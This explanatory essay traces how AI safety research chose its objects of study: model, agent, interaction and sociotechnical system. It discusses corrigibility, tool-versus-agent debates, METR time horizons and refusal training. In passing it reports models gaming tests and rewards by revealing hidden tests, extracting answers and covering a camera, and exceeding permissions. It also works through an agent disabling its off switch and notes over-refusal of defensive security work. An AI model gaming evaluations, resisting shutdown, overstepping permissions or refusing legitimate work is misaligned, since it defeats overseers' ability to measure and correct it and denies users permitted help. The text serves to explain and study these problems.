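# How the Choice of Unit of Analysis Shaped Competing Research Agendas in AI Safety

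## What is a unit of analysis, and which ones do AI safety researchers use?

Social scientists use the term "unit of analysis" for the thing a study makes claims about. The unit varies within AI safety, the field that tries to prevent artificial intelligence from causing harm, whether the harm is a wrong answer about a medicine or the loss of human control over very capable machines. Some researchers test a trained network. Others observe what software built on such a network does when it has a task and a set of tools. Others record conversations between people and chatbots, or study how a chatbot is used in the hospital that bought it.

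The choice of unit matters because a claim can be true of one unit and false of another. In one medical experiment, language models working alone named a relevant illness about 95% of the time, while people using the same models did so about a third of the time. Whether the technology "works" therefore depends on whether the unit is the model alone or a person using it.

### Analysis, observation and intervention

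DeCarlo (2018), in the textbook chapter *Unit of analysis and unit of observation*, defines the unit of analysis as the entity a researcher wants to be able to say something about at the end of a study. The unit of observation is what the researcher measures. The two are often the same, but they can differ. In DeCarlo's example, a researcher studying young children's addiction to electronic gadgets may question their parents and teachers, since the children may not report their own behaviour accurately. The conclusions are still about the children. The unit of analysis can also be less tangible than a person or an organisation. Chen, León-Pérez and colleagues, in the textbook chapter *Sampling*, note that a study of how people engage with one another may take each conversation as its unit, rather than each speaker.

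Mixing up units of analysis leads to two errors. The ecological fallacy is drawing conclusions about individuals from data on groups. Someone who sees a hospital's error rate rise after it buys a chatbot, and concludes that the model gives bad answers, comes close to making this error. Reductionism, in DeCarlo's sense, is drawing conclusions about a group from data on its parts, such as inferring from a model's exam score that a hospital using the model will be safe.

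The unit of intervention is the thing that someone changes. Health researchers have had to be careful about it because a reform may apply to a whole clinic while its results show up in patients. *Patient or treatment centre?*, an article on cancer care, recommends considering trials that assign whole organisations to the new arrangement or the old one, with data from enough patients in each to represent how the organisation performs. In such trials, the treatment centre is both what changes and what researchers judge, using measurements from patients. *Variation in Research Designs Used to Test the Effectiveness of Dissemination*, a review of studies on how to spread better health practices, recorded the unit of assignment separately from the target of the intervention. Researchers assigned the intervention by organisation in 67% of the studies but aimed it at the organisation alone in only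 12%.

A researcher can find a fault in one unit of analysis and fix it in another. For example, when a chatbot's conversations go wrong, an engineer can sometimes fix the problem by rewriting the instructions that the software gives the model, without changing the model or asking users to behave differently.

### The four units

A model is a trained network that turns inputs into outputs using its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An agent is a system that selects actions in an environment in pursuit of a goal. Today an agent is usually a model inside a harness, the software that gives it prompts, memory, tools and permissions. An interaction is the exchange between a person and an AI, or among several AIs, studied as it unfolds. A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, organisations, rules and incentives that determine its effects.

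A recent piece of notation helps to keep these apart. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of AI agents, argue that any reported result belongs to a configured system:

S = (M, H, E, U)

M is the model and H is the harness. E is the environment, which supplies the system's observations, its possible actions and their consequences. U is the user or institution that delegates authority to the system. Zhu and Cai do not assign these components to the four units, but a rough mapping is possible.

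| Unit of analysis | Letters it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | M | Harness, environment and all people |
| Agent | M and H, acting in E on a goal from U | How U and other people behave |
| Interaction | M, H and the person in the exchange, often U; or several pairs of M and H | Most of the organisation around the exchange |
| Sociotechnical system | M, H, E and U, plus affected people and institutions | Whatever lies past the boundary the researcher draws |

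The reason for separating M from H is practical. Zhu and Cai cite SWE-agent, a system for repairing software, whose designers gave a language model purpose-built commands for searching and editing code. The design of the commands affected how well the system performed, so its score didn't depend on the model's weights alone. They make a similar complaint about the phrase "more agentic", which people use for a stronger model, a richer harness, a longer task or access to a more consequential environment, even though none of these implies the others.

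Zhu and Cai exclude affected people and institutions from U, because a person can bear the consequences of a system without having operated it or given it any authority. For example, a landlord might use an agent to screen a tenant's application. Such people need their own ways to learn of a decision, contest it and obtain a remedy. Even an employee who supervises an agent is not necessarily U, if the authority comes from the employer. S therefore includes more than the agent but less than the sociotechnical system.

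It is hard to define what counts as an interaction. Woolley, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials*, include cases where a person only perceives an AI's output, or an AI only detects a person's input, even if nothing visible follows. By this definition, a doctor who reads a computer's warning and dismisses it has interacted with the computer, but one who never notices the warning probably has not. When Woolley, Collins and colleagues applied their categories to 15 registered trials, they found that the records often left unclear whether the person or the machine acted first and how much oversight the person had.

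The sociotechnical system is the oldest of these ideas. Chen and Metcalf, in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, trace the term to researchers at Britain's Tavistock Institute who studied a coal mine after the Second World War. The owner had brought in large machines that should have raised output, but discontent and slowdowns cancelled the gains. The miners had worked in small, stable teams and been paid by weight, and the machines broke up the teams. The researchers concluded that they had to understand the machinery and the miners' social life as a single unit. For AI, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) lists the model, the software that runs it and the interface as parts of such a unit, along with operators, users, subjects, protocols and work instructions. Some researchers go further and hold, as in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), that safety is a property only of the whole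 system.

An earlier proposal, *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019), called for a science that would observe machines much as biologists observe animals. It divided the subject differently, into three scales: individual machines, collectives of machines, and hybrid systems of machines and people. At the individual scale, a researcher can follow one machine across many conditions or put many machines into the same condition. The collective scale covers effects such as flash crashes, in which trading algorithms react to one another and prices collapse. The hybrid scale covers influence in both directions, as when news-ranking software changes people's opinions and their clicks change the software. Rahwan and colleagues used "AI agents" for any algorithm that makes decisions, simple or complex, so their "individual machine" includes both the model and the agent. The distinction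 between the two mattered little in 2019, but it became much more important once developers began putting the same language model into many harnesses.

### One missed emergency

Suppose a man tells his clinic's chatbot that his calf has been sore for two days and asks what helps a strained muscle. The chatbot gives sound general advice: rest, a cold pack, gentle movement, and a call to the clinic if things get worse. He doesn't mention that he has been short of breath since the morning. A painful calf together with breathlessness can mean that a blood clot has reached the lungs, which is an emergency. By evening he feels worse and calls the clinic, but it has cut its phone line to save money and now takes messages through a web form. He sends one, and a nurse reads it the next day.

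Someone who studies the model would put the man's question to the model alone many times and ask doctors to grade the answers, which would probably pass. A careful tester would then add the missing symptom and check that the advice changes to calling an ambulance. If it doesn't, the model needs further training. If it does, the only fault left to find in the model is that it didn't ask about the symptom, and a developer can train it to do that too. Such tests are easy to run and repeat. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of three language models on ten medical scenarios written by doctors. Given the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but chose the right course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, in only 56.3%.

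If the chatbot is treated as an agent, it has a goal and a choice of actions. Suppose it can ask a follow-up question, book an appointment or page a nurse, and the clinic has told it to settle enquiries without using staff time. Without such powers it would hardly count as an agent, and Zhu and Cai leave plain chat systems out of their review. The failure is that it gave advice and closed the enquiry when it could have asked about other symptoms. The evidence is a log of the actions it could have taken and those it took, along with reruns of the same weights under different instructions. The remedy might be a new goal, a compulsory set of screening questions, or permission to page a nurse.

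Published tests show how much the set-up can matter. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave OpenAI's consumer health product 60 written cases under varying conditions and found that it recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. A follow-up, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), put four of the emergency cases to six other models in several formats. The share of answers that were not urgent enough ranged from 16.7% to 50.0%, depending on the format. The researchers varied a test rather than a company's product, but here too, neither figure can be attributed to the weights alone.

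Information was lost in the interaction between users and models. Bean and colleagues also gave their scenarios to 1,298 members of the British public and assigned most of them one of the three models to consult. These participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than a control group free to use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that contained only part of the needed information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answers. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may well ask better questions, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about chatbots today, though the study's design is less dated.

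Any symptom that the man in the invented case didn't type is missing from the transcript. Bean and colleagues could detect omissions because they had written the scenarios and knew what each participant knew. A researcher with only the clinic's chat logs would see a sensible question and a sensible reply. Doctors deal with this problem by taking a history, and *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic outpatient study in which the referral letter and the history were enough to reach the eventually accepted diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients. The same paper describes a test of several models with and without a short added instruction on getting patients into care, which addresses a problem in the consultation by changing the prompt. Other remedies include trials with real users before release and an opening question about whether anything else feels wrong.

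A researcher who studied the case as a sociotechnical system would focus on the phone line. The evidence would include the budget decision, how long web forms wait to be read, interviews with staff, and a comparison of missed emergencies before and after the cut. It would also include what patients do after they get advice, which a test of answers cannot reveal. In one study covered by the review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (2026), 53% of patients whom the tool had classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. The review found no reports of serious harm attributable to AI triage. The researcher might also ask why the man consulted a chatbot. GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026) describes a medical commentary that treats the habit as a sign of poor access to care, though this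 is an interpretation, not a measurement. The remedies are to restore the line or to make a named person responsible for reading messages within the hour. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues more generally that decisions about where to intervene should consider organisational processes and professional training as well as data and models.

U could be the clinic, which gave the chatbot its authority, or the patient, who asked the question. If U is the clinic, the patient is an affected person outside S. The phone line is also hard to place. The chatbot's advice depended on it, but the chatbot never acted on it, so an analyst who defined E narrowly would leave it out and find nothing wrong with the system.

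The four accounts are compatible. Either a follow-up question or a receptionist would probably have caught the emergency, but the two fixes also help different people. A better-trained model helps every clinic that uses it, while a working phone line also helps patients who never open the chatbot.

### Two communities

The alignment community consists of researchers who try to make AI pursue the goals people intend, many of them motivated by the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes "value alignment" as an attempt to build provably beneficial systems that learn what humans prefer, which makes the agent and its goals the natural thing to study. That description fits only part of the community. Some members prove theorems about idealised agents, some examine the inner workings of networks, and others work on policy. They also disagree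 about how likely a catastrophe is.

The AI ethics community works on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social harms of AI, and many of its members publish at FAccT, a conference named after the first three. They often study software that scores borrowers, directs police patrols or informs parole decisions. Their units of analysis also vary. Some researchers write mathematical definitions of fairness for a single classifier, which is work on a model, while others interview the people a system has sorted. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) treats AI safety and fair machine learning as separate subfields, each with its own abstractions for separating a technical system from the society around it.

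The two communities have quarrelled over which harms deserve attention, but no unit of analysis is exclusive to either. Chen and Metcalf, who write from the sociotechnical side, call their approach a complement to technical analysis and include catastrophic injury to humanity among the harms that concern them. They cite OpenAI's 2023 announcement of Superalignment, a project to align AI systems much smarter than people, as one of several company documents that use the word "sociotechnical".

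## Why did early alignment research study the agent?

The first alignment researchers had no advanced AI to examine. In the early 2000s the most capable programs played chess, ranked web pages and filtered spam, but the researchers worried about machines that might arrive decades later. Nobody could predict how engineers would build those machines, so the researchers needed a theory that did not depend on the method. Economics and decision theory already had a suitable model in the rational agent, which has beliefs and preferences and chooses actions. The standard textbook, Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, also described AI as the study of agents that perceive an environment and act on it. The researchers also feared that people would lose control to a machine, which seemed to require a machine that acts.

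### The expected-utility agent

The agent of early theory has beliefs, in the form of probabilities, and a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number. For each action a that it could take, it works out the expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes action a, and U(o) is how much the agent values that outcome. The agent takes the action with the highest total. Suppose a delivery agent values a delivered parcel at 10 and a lost one at 0. Taking a free road that gets the parcel delivered 90% of the time is worth 9. Taking a toll road that gets it delivered 95% of the time but costs 1 is worth 8.5, so the agent takes the free road. The formula doesn't depend on neural networks or any other particular technology.

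Several worries follow from the formula, and the simplest is goal specification. The agent maximises U as its designers wrote it and gives no weight to anything they left out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), argued in *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* (2011) that human values have many parts, and that leaving out even one could ruin the result. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, used the enchanted broom that fills a cauldron in *Fantasia* to illustrate the difficulty in a 2017 talk, *Ensuring Smarter-than-Human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*. The broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. After a few buckets, it might be 99% sure that the cauldron is full. Another bucket would raise that to 99.9%, and flooding the workshop wouldn't lower the score. An agent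 that maximises the probability of success therefore never has a reason to stop, even when the task is as small as filling one cauldron.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument more general in *Superintelligence* (2014). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a machine wouldn't adopt human values just by becoming more intelligent. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same intermediate steps useful, such as staying in operation, keeping their present goals, becoming more intelligent, and acquiring better technology and more resources, because each makes them more likely to get the outcomes they value. Yudkowsky had reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), which argued that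 a machine could endanger people without malice because it had other uses for the matter they are made of.

Shutdown is a special case, and a simple calculation shows why it's difficult. Suppose that finishing a job is worth 10 to an agent, being switched off first is worth 0, and the operators will press the off switch with probability 0.2. If the agent leaves the switch alone, its expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it disables the switch, which reduces the value by 0.5, it expects 9.5. It therefore disables the switch, even though it has no wish to survive for its own sake.

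The obvious fix is to reward the agent for being switched off. If the reward is 12, the agent does better by provoking the operators into pressing the switch. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examines rewards that exactly balance the loss, which in the example means a reward of 10. The agent then expects 10 if it leaves the switch alone and 9.5 if it disables it, so it has no reason to interfere. But it also has no reason to maintain the switch. If the switch breaks and repairing it would reduce the agent's total by 0.1, the agent gets 9.9 by repairing it and 10 by leaving it broken. Soares wanted a method that let operators switch the agent off, gave the agent no incentive to control whether they did, and gave it an incentive to keep the switch working. In 2017 he reported that nobody had found a method that did all three. Assistance games, in which the machine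 is unsure what people want, are another attempt at the problem.

*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out a research agenda in three parts. The largest, on "highly reliable agent designs", covered how an agent should model a world that contains it, choose between actions, and reason about mathematical facts it hasn't had time to compute. It also covered whether an agent could justifiably trust a successor more intelligent than itself. Another part, on error tolerance, covered shutdown and correction. The third concerned value specification, including how a machine could learn what people value from examples that fit many different rules.

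The agenda put theory before engineering. In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Soares defended this order by pointing to the history of chess. Claude Shannon described in 1950 how a computer with unlimited time could play perfectly, decades before any computer could beat the world champion. The analogy is only partly convincing, because Shannon knew the rules of chess, while MIRI's researchers had to guess what sort of thing a future AI would be.

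Another problem is that the formula can describe any behaviour. Rohin Shah pointed out in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) that even a robot that only twitches maximises some utility function, one that assigns the highest value to a history full of twitching. Such a robot has no use for money or power. Bostrom's conclusions also require that the agent cares about the state of the world over a fairly long period and is good at changing it. By 2012, people already disagreed about whether anyone would build machines like that.

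### Tools or agents

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute. In one part, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he accused the institute of neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example was Google Maps, which compares several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. According to Karnofsky, Google Maps has no overall quantity to maximise and so no reason to trick anyone.

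Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions that begin the same way, by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given existing data D. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely consequences of A, while an agent carries out A. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can have the software report A instead of carrying it out. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software allowed this and that tools should be "our default picture" of advanced AI. If he was right, much of the theory above was unnecessary, because people could use a powerful tool to work out the remaining safety problems. He complained that the institute's favourite papers had assumed without argument that advanced AI would be an agent. Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives", for example, included having goals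 in its definition of AI.

He also anticipated the reply that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that a programmer reckless enough to do that would hardly slow down to apply a theory of friendly AI, and that the sensible precaution would be security measures to stop anyone from launching such an agent.

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* appeared the same year. It left open whether a tool might be the best design but disputed that a tool would be simple. A tool that plans better than people needs a model of the world, a way to find the user within that model, and a search method that doesn't try every option. An agent needs the same parts. Yudkowsky wanted specialists who could read a design's equations and see what it would do. His example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an ideal agent, whose equations imply that it would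 try to seize control of its own reward.

The step Karnofsky had called a summary was harder than it sounded. The chess computer Deep Blue's full reason for recommending a pawn move is a tree of billions of possible games. People may be unable to check a tool's explanation of why a DNA sequence would yield a cure for cancer. Designers might therefore score the tool on how well the user understands the consequences, but that creates a new goal to exploit. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader's comment, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool predicts with great confidence that the patient will soon die of it, and the patient commits suicide. This outcome meets the request as worded, and the tool's prediction was accurate.

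Yudkowsky also denied that most software makes suggestions. Computers reallocate memory without user approval, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the software they interact with and overlook the rest. A short post, *Tools want to become agents*, added that the best plan for almost any goal would use the most effective resources available. A powerful tool is one of its owner's most effective resources, so the best plan might well be to let the tool act.

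The essayist Gwern Branwen moved the argument to economics in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016. People want results, and advice is a substitute; they would rather be driven somewhere than given excellent directions. Human approval also takes time. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a process takes, even an infinitely fast machine can make the whole process at most 1/h times as fast. A trading firm whose staff account for half of the delay can therefore at most double its speed, while a rival that doesn't wait for staff can go faster. People may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, the person at first improved the play, but by about 2007 human mistakes as trivial as a misclick were deciding games.

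Gwern also claimed that agents would be more intelligent as well as more profitable. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which outside resources to consult should learn more efficiently than one that can't. And an agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. Gwern conceded that this holds only if the agent has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Law and the fear of rare disasters might slow the shift to agents, but the pressure to build them would remain.

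By 2026 Gwern had won the economic argument. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a new model, promotes it as a way for customers to delegate tasks such as filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising calendars. Yudkowsky and Soares now use the same argument. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that companies make their AIs agentic because customers want it. So Karnofsky's default picture didn't last, although it fitted the chatbots of the early 2020s quite well, since they returned text and left it to a person to act.

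He was right, however, that developers can separate proposing an action from carrying it out. They now do this in the harness, so the same model can draft an email for approval in one product and send it in another. Today's agents also gained much of their ability by predicting large, fixed collections of text, which is closer to a tool's training than to an agent's. This counts against the stronger form of Gwern's claim about intelligence. Gwern himself drew a different lesson from GPT-3, a text predictor from 2020 that could imitate an agent although nobody had trained it to act. Eric Drexler proposed a third arrangement, in which many narrow AI services replace one general agent.

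Yudkowsky's record is also mixed. He was right that a good recommendation might be impossible to explain, and a trained network has no list of scored options for a user to inspect. But nobody built an agent like the broom, with a utility function written by hand, and a language model told to fill a cauldron understands that the workshop should stay dry. The remaining problems come from training and vary between models. In one OpenAI test, models faced a difficult or impossible task and could go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the released product's safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI was testing its own products, but the result suggests that a more capable agent need not exceed its permissions more often.

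### Five problems in one loop

Early theory gave engineers little to try out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, still studied the agent, but within ordinary machine learning. It focuses on reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeatedly observes its environment, acts and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Training makes actions that led to high reward more likely. The paper's running example is a robot that cleans an office. Each of the five problems it describes is a fault at a different point in the loop of observation, action and reward.

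| Problem | Where it sits in the loop | What the robot does | One suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The reward omits part of the environment | Knocks over a vase to clean faster | Penalise unnecessary changes |
| Reward hacking | The link between the environment and the reward | Blinds itself so that it sees no mess | Combine several kinds of reward |
| Scalable oversight | The person behind the reward can't check every action | Throws away a phone along with the sweet wrappers | Learn from occasional checks |
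| Safe exploration | The agent's actions while it is still learning | Tries a wet mop on an electrical socket | Practise in simulation |
| Distributional shift | The environment changes after training | Cleans a factory floor as if it were an office | Detect unfamiliar conditions and act cautiously |

Reward hacking is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the office contains ten pieces of rubbish and the designers set the reward as follows:

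reward = − visible mess − effort

If the robot cleans properly, two items remain and the work takes 3 units of effort, for a reward of −5. If it covers its camera, it sees no items and uses 1 unit of effort, for a reward of −1. Doing nothing earns −10. A robot that maximises reward therefore covers the camera. If the designers could base the reward on the actual mess, cleaning would still earn −5, but covering the camera would earn −11, which is worse than doing nothing. The reward matches what the designers want except when the robot covers its camera, so a test in which the robot can't reach its camera would never reveal the fault.

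One remedy is to penalize the robot for covering the camera. If the designers always catch it, any penalty above 4 is enough. If they catch it one time in ten, the penalty must exceed 40, because the robot responds to the expected penalty. Reward hacking therefore gets worse when oversight is poor. It would be safer to measure the mess with a sensor that the robot can't reach, which changes the environment but not the agent.

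Jack Clark and Amodei described a real case the same year in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). They had trained an agent on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats. It never finished the race, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

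Researchers could measure the five problems and use the loop to decide where to look. But the loop contains only one agent, and the person who set the reward appears only as a source of numbers. It leaves out why the office wanted a robot and what happened to the cleaners. Raji and Dobbe later reread the paper in light of accidents with systems already in use.

### From toy worlds to a week's work

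To test a theory about goals and actions, researchers need something that has a goal and can act. Early tests put agents in tiny simulated worlds. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) presented eight, each made of squares on a grid. In one, the agent may be interrupted on its way to a goal, but it can press a button that disables the interruption. In another, the quick route pushes a box into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. Several of the worlds had both a reward that the agent could see and a hidden score that measured what the designers wanted. The two learning agents tested did poorly. The simplicity of these worlds makes the cause of a failure easy to identify, but it also means that researchers can learn little from them about an agent working in an office or on the internet.

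Language models made more realistic tests possible. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, introduced its best-known measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI succeeds half the time. METR first times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve to the AI's successes and failures, which one can write as:

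p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is how long a task takes a person, p(t) is the AI's chance of completing it, b sets how steeply that chance falls as t grows, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the chance is one half. If b is 1, the AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's results page, corrects common misreadings. The AI usually finishes tasks several times faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon doesn't measure how long it runs. Nor does it mean that the AI has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR measures an agent, because its staff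 connect each model to a harness, which they adjust on a small set of practice tasks. They then run the agent six times on each test task.

The figures rose quickly in 2026. When Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made her forecasts in January, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Her median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by early March. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

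METR then added longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information and puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is around the upper end of the range Cotra had thought likely in January.

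The trend is more reliable than any single figure. Human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how errors in them would affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AIs to show that equal multiples of human time aren't equally hard steps for AI. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take half an hour, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

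The kind of task matters more. Most of METR's original tasks are self-contained and can be marked by a program, so they suit a newcomer with clear instructions better than an employee who knows the project. The November update added work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal notes that METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Faisal also reports Ramez Naam's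 calculations from company data, which give a horizon for real work, at an 80% success rate, of about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. A gap that large suggests that the environment and marking method account for much of what the time horizon measures.

Like the cleaning robot, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated when METR (2026) tried to measure it in June 2026, and the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated the cheating. In one task, the agent put code in intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had run in the same basic harness. It also thought the wording of the harness's prompts could affect the rate, which makes the cheating hard to attribute to the weights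 alone.

An agent's cheating doesn't show what goal it was pursuing. In ordinary training, an answer that scores well with the grader usually satisfies users and developers too, so good behaviour is consistent with several goals. A researcher could separate these goals by teaching a model that its grader rewards one thing and its users or developers want another, then observing which it follows. A model that followed the grader would be pursuing reward much as early theorists feared, except that it would have learned the goal in training rather than been given it explicitly by a designer.

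Other tests measure only whether an agent can reach an assigned goal. In a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attacks, the goal is to break in. If nobody defends the network, a break-in is good evidence of what the agent can do unopposed, but weaker evidence of how it would fare against a company whose security staff are watching.

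## How did the model become the main object of testing, and can a model be safe by itself?

In the 2010s, theorists argued about which kind of advanced AI would be safest. Scott Alexander listed the main candidates in a 2023 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten: agents, genies (which carry out one order and wait for the next), and oracles (which answer questions). The first AIs general enough to make the argument urgent were large language models, which didn't fit any of these descriptions. Their developers had trained them to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text. Such a model continues whatever text it is given, such as half a chess game or half a love letter. No engineer had written down a goal for it, so researchers began to test the model itself.

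### One set of weights, many uses

Most earlier AI software did one task. People worried about a credit-scoring program, for example, could examine the bank that used it. A language model has no single obvious setting to examine. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report by researchers at Stanford University, used the name "foundation model" for a network that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. It warned that all the adapted versions inherit the original's defects.

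*Picking on the Same Person*, a study of what happens when many organisations share the same AI components, adds an economic reason to expect this. Training a foundation model costs so much that its owners must reuse it widely to recover the expense. Suppose 200 employers screen job applications with software. If each employer built its own program, the programs would probably make different mistakes, and an applicant wrongly rejected by one might get past another. If all 200 programs use the same model, they may all wrongly reject the same applicant. But a repair to the model also reaches all 200 employers at once.

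A model is also convenient to study. It's a file of numbers that stays the same until somebody trains it again, so a tester can ask it 10,000 questions in March and repeat them in June. The developer has the file before any customer does, and if the answers are bad, it can delay the release and try to fix them with further training. None of this is true of the hospitals and schools that will eventually use the model.

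*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this kind of work "upstream" because it considers a model before anyone has chosen an application. Safety engineers traditionally work "downstream", assessing a self-driving car, for example, against the roads, speed limits and weather it will encounter.

### How developers test and change a model

Refusal training was the most visible of the new methods. A developer collects requests, decides which ones the model should answer, and trains it to answer those and decline the rest. This works well when a request is openly malicious. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI moved away from refusal training because the model has to guess the user's intent, and in fields such as biology and computer security the same question can serve a good or a bad purpose.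 OpenAI's alternative trains the model to judge its own answer rather than the user's intent. Someone who asks how to open a lock without a key might get an explanation of how locks work, but no instructions for a particular model of lock.

A model can misjudge a user's intent by reacting to particular words. Scale Labs examined requests from people defending computer networks and found that a model was 2.72 times more likely to refuse when the request contained words such as "exploit" or "payload". Telling the model that the work was defensive didn't remove the effect. The model refused 18.9% of requests about responding to an attack, but none about analysing logs, which is also defensive work but involves few of those words.

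In red teaming, people act as attackers, looking for inputs that produce forbidden or dangerous output. Developers use the successful attacks in further training. Some attacks exploit the network's training as a text predictor. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) notes that once an answer begins by agreeing to help, the most probable continuation is help, so an attacker only has to force the opening words. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, since the next attacker may have more time or a better idea.

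Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, including tasks it would normally refuse. An evaluator might test whether it can find flaws in software or correct a mistake in a laboratory procedure. Refusals can hide these abilities, because a model that declines every question looks the same as one that can't answer them. Evaluators therefore often use a version without the usual safeguards. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) lists the evaluation of dangerous capabilities among the field's familiar research topics, along with model interpretation.

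Developers publish many of the results in documents that began in the AI ethics community. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "model cards", short statements of what a model was for and how well it performed for different groups of people. One of their examples covered a program that detected smiles in photographs. The system cards for today's largest models are much longer. OpenAI's 2023 card for GPT-4 drew on work by more than 50 outside experts who looked for dangers before release. Anthropic has used the cards for its Claude models to report which tasks a model prefers and when it expresses distress. A system card usually covers the developer's safeguards as well as the weights, but it can't describe harnesses that customers build after it is published.

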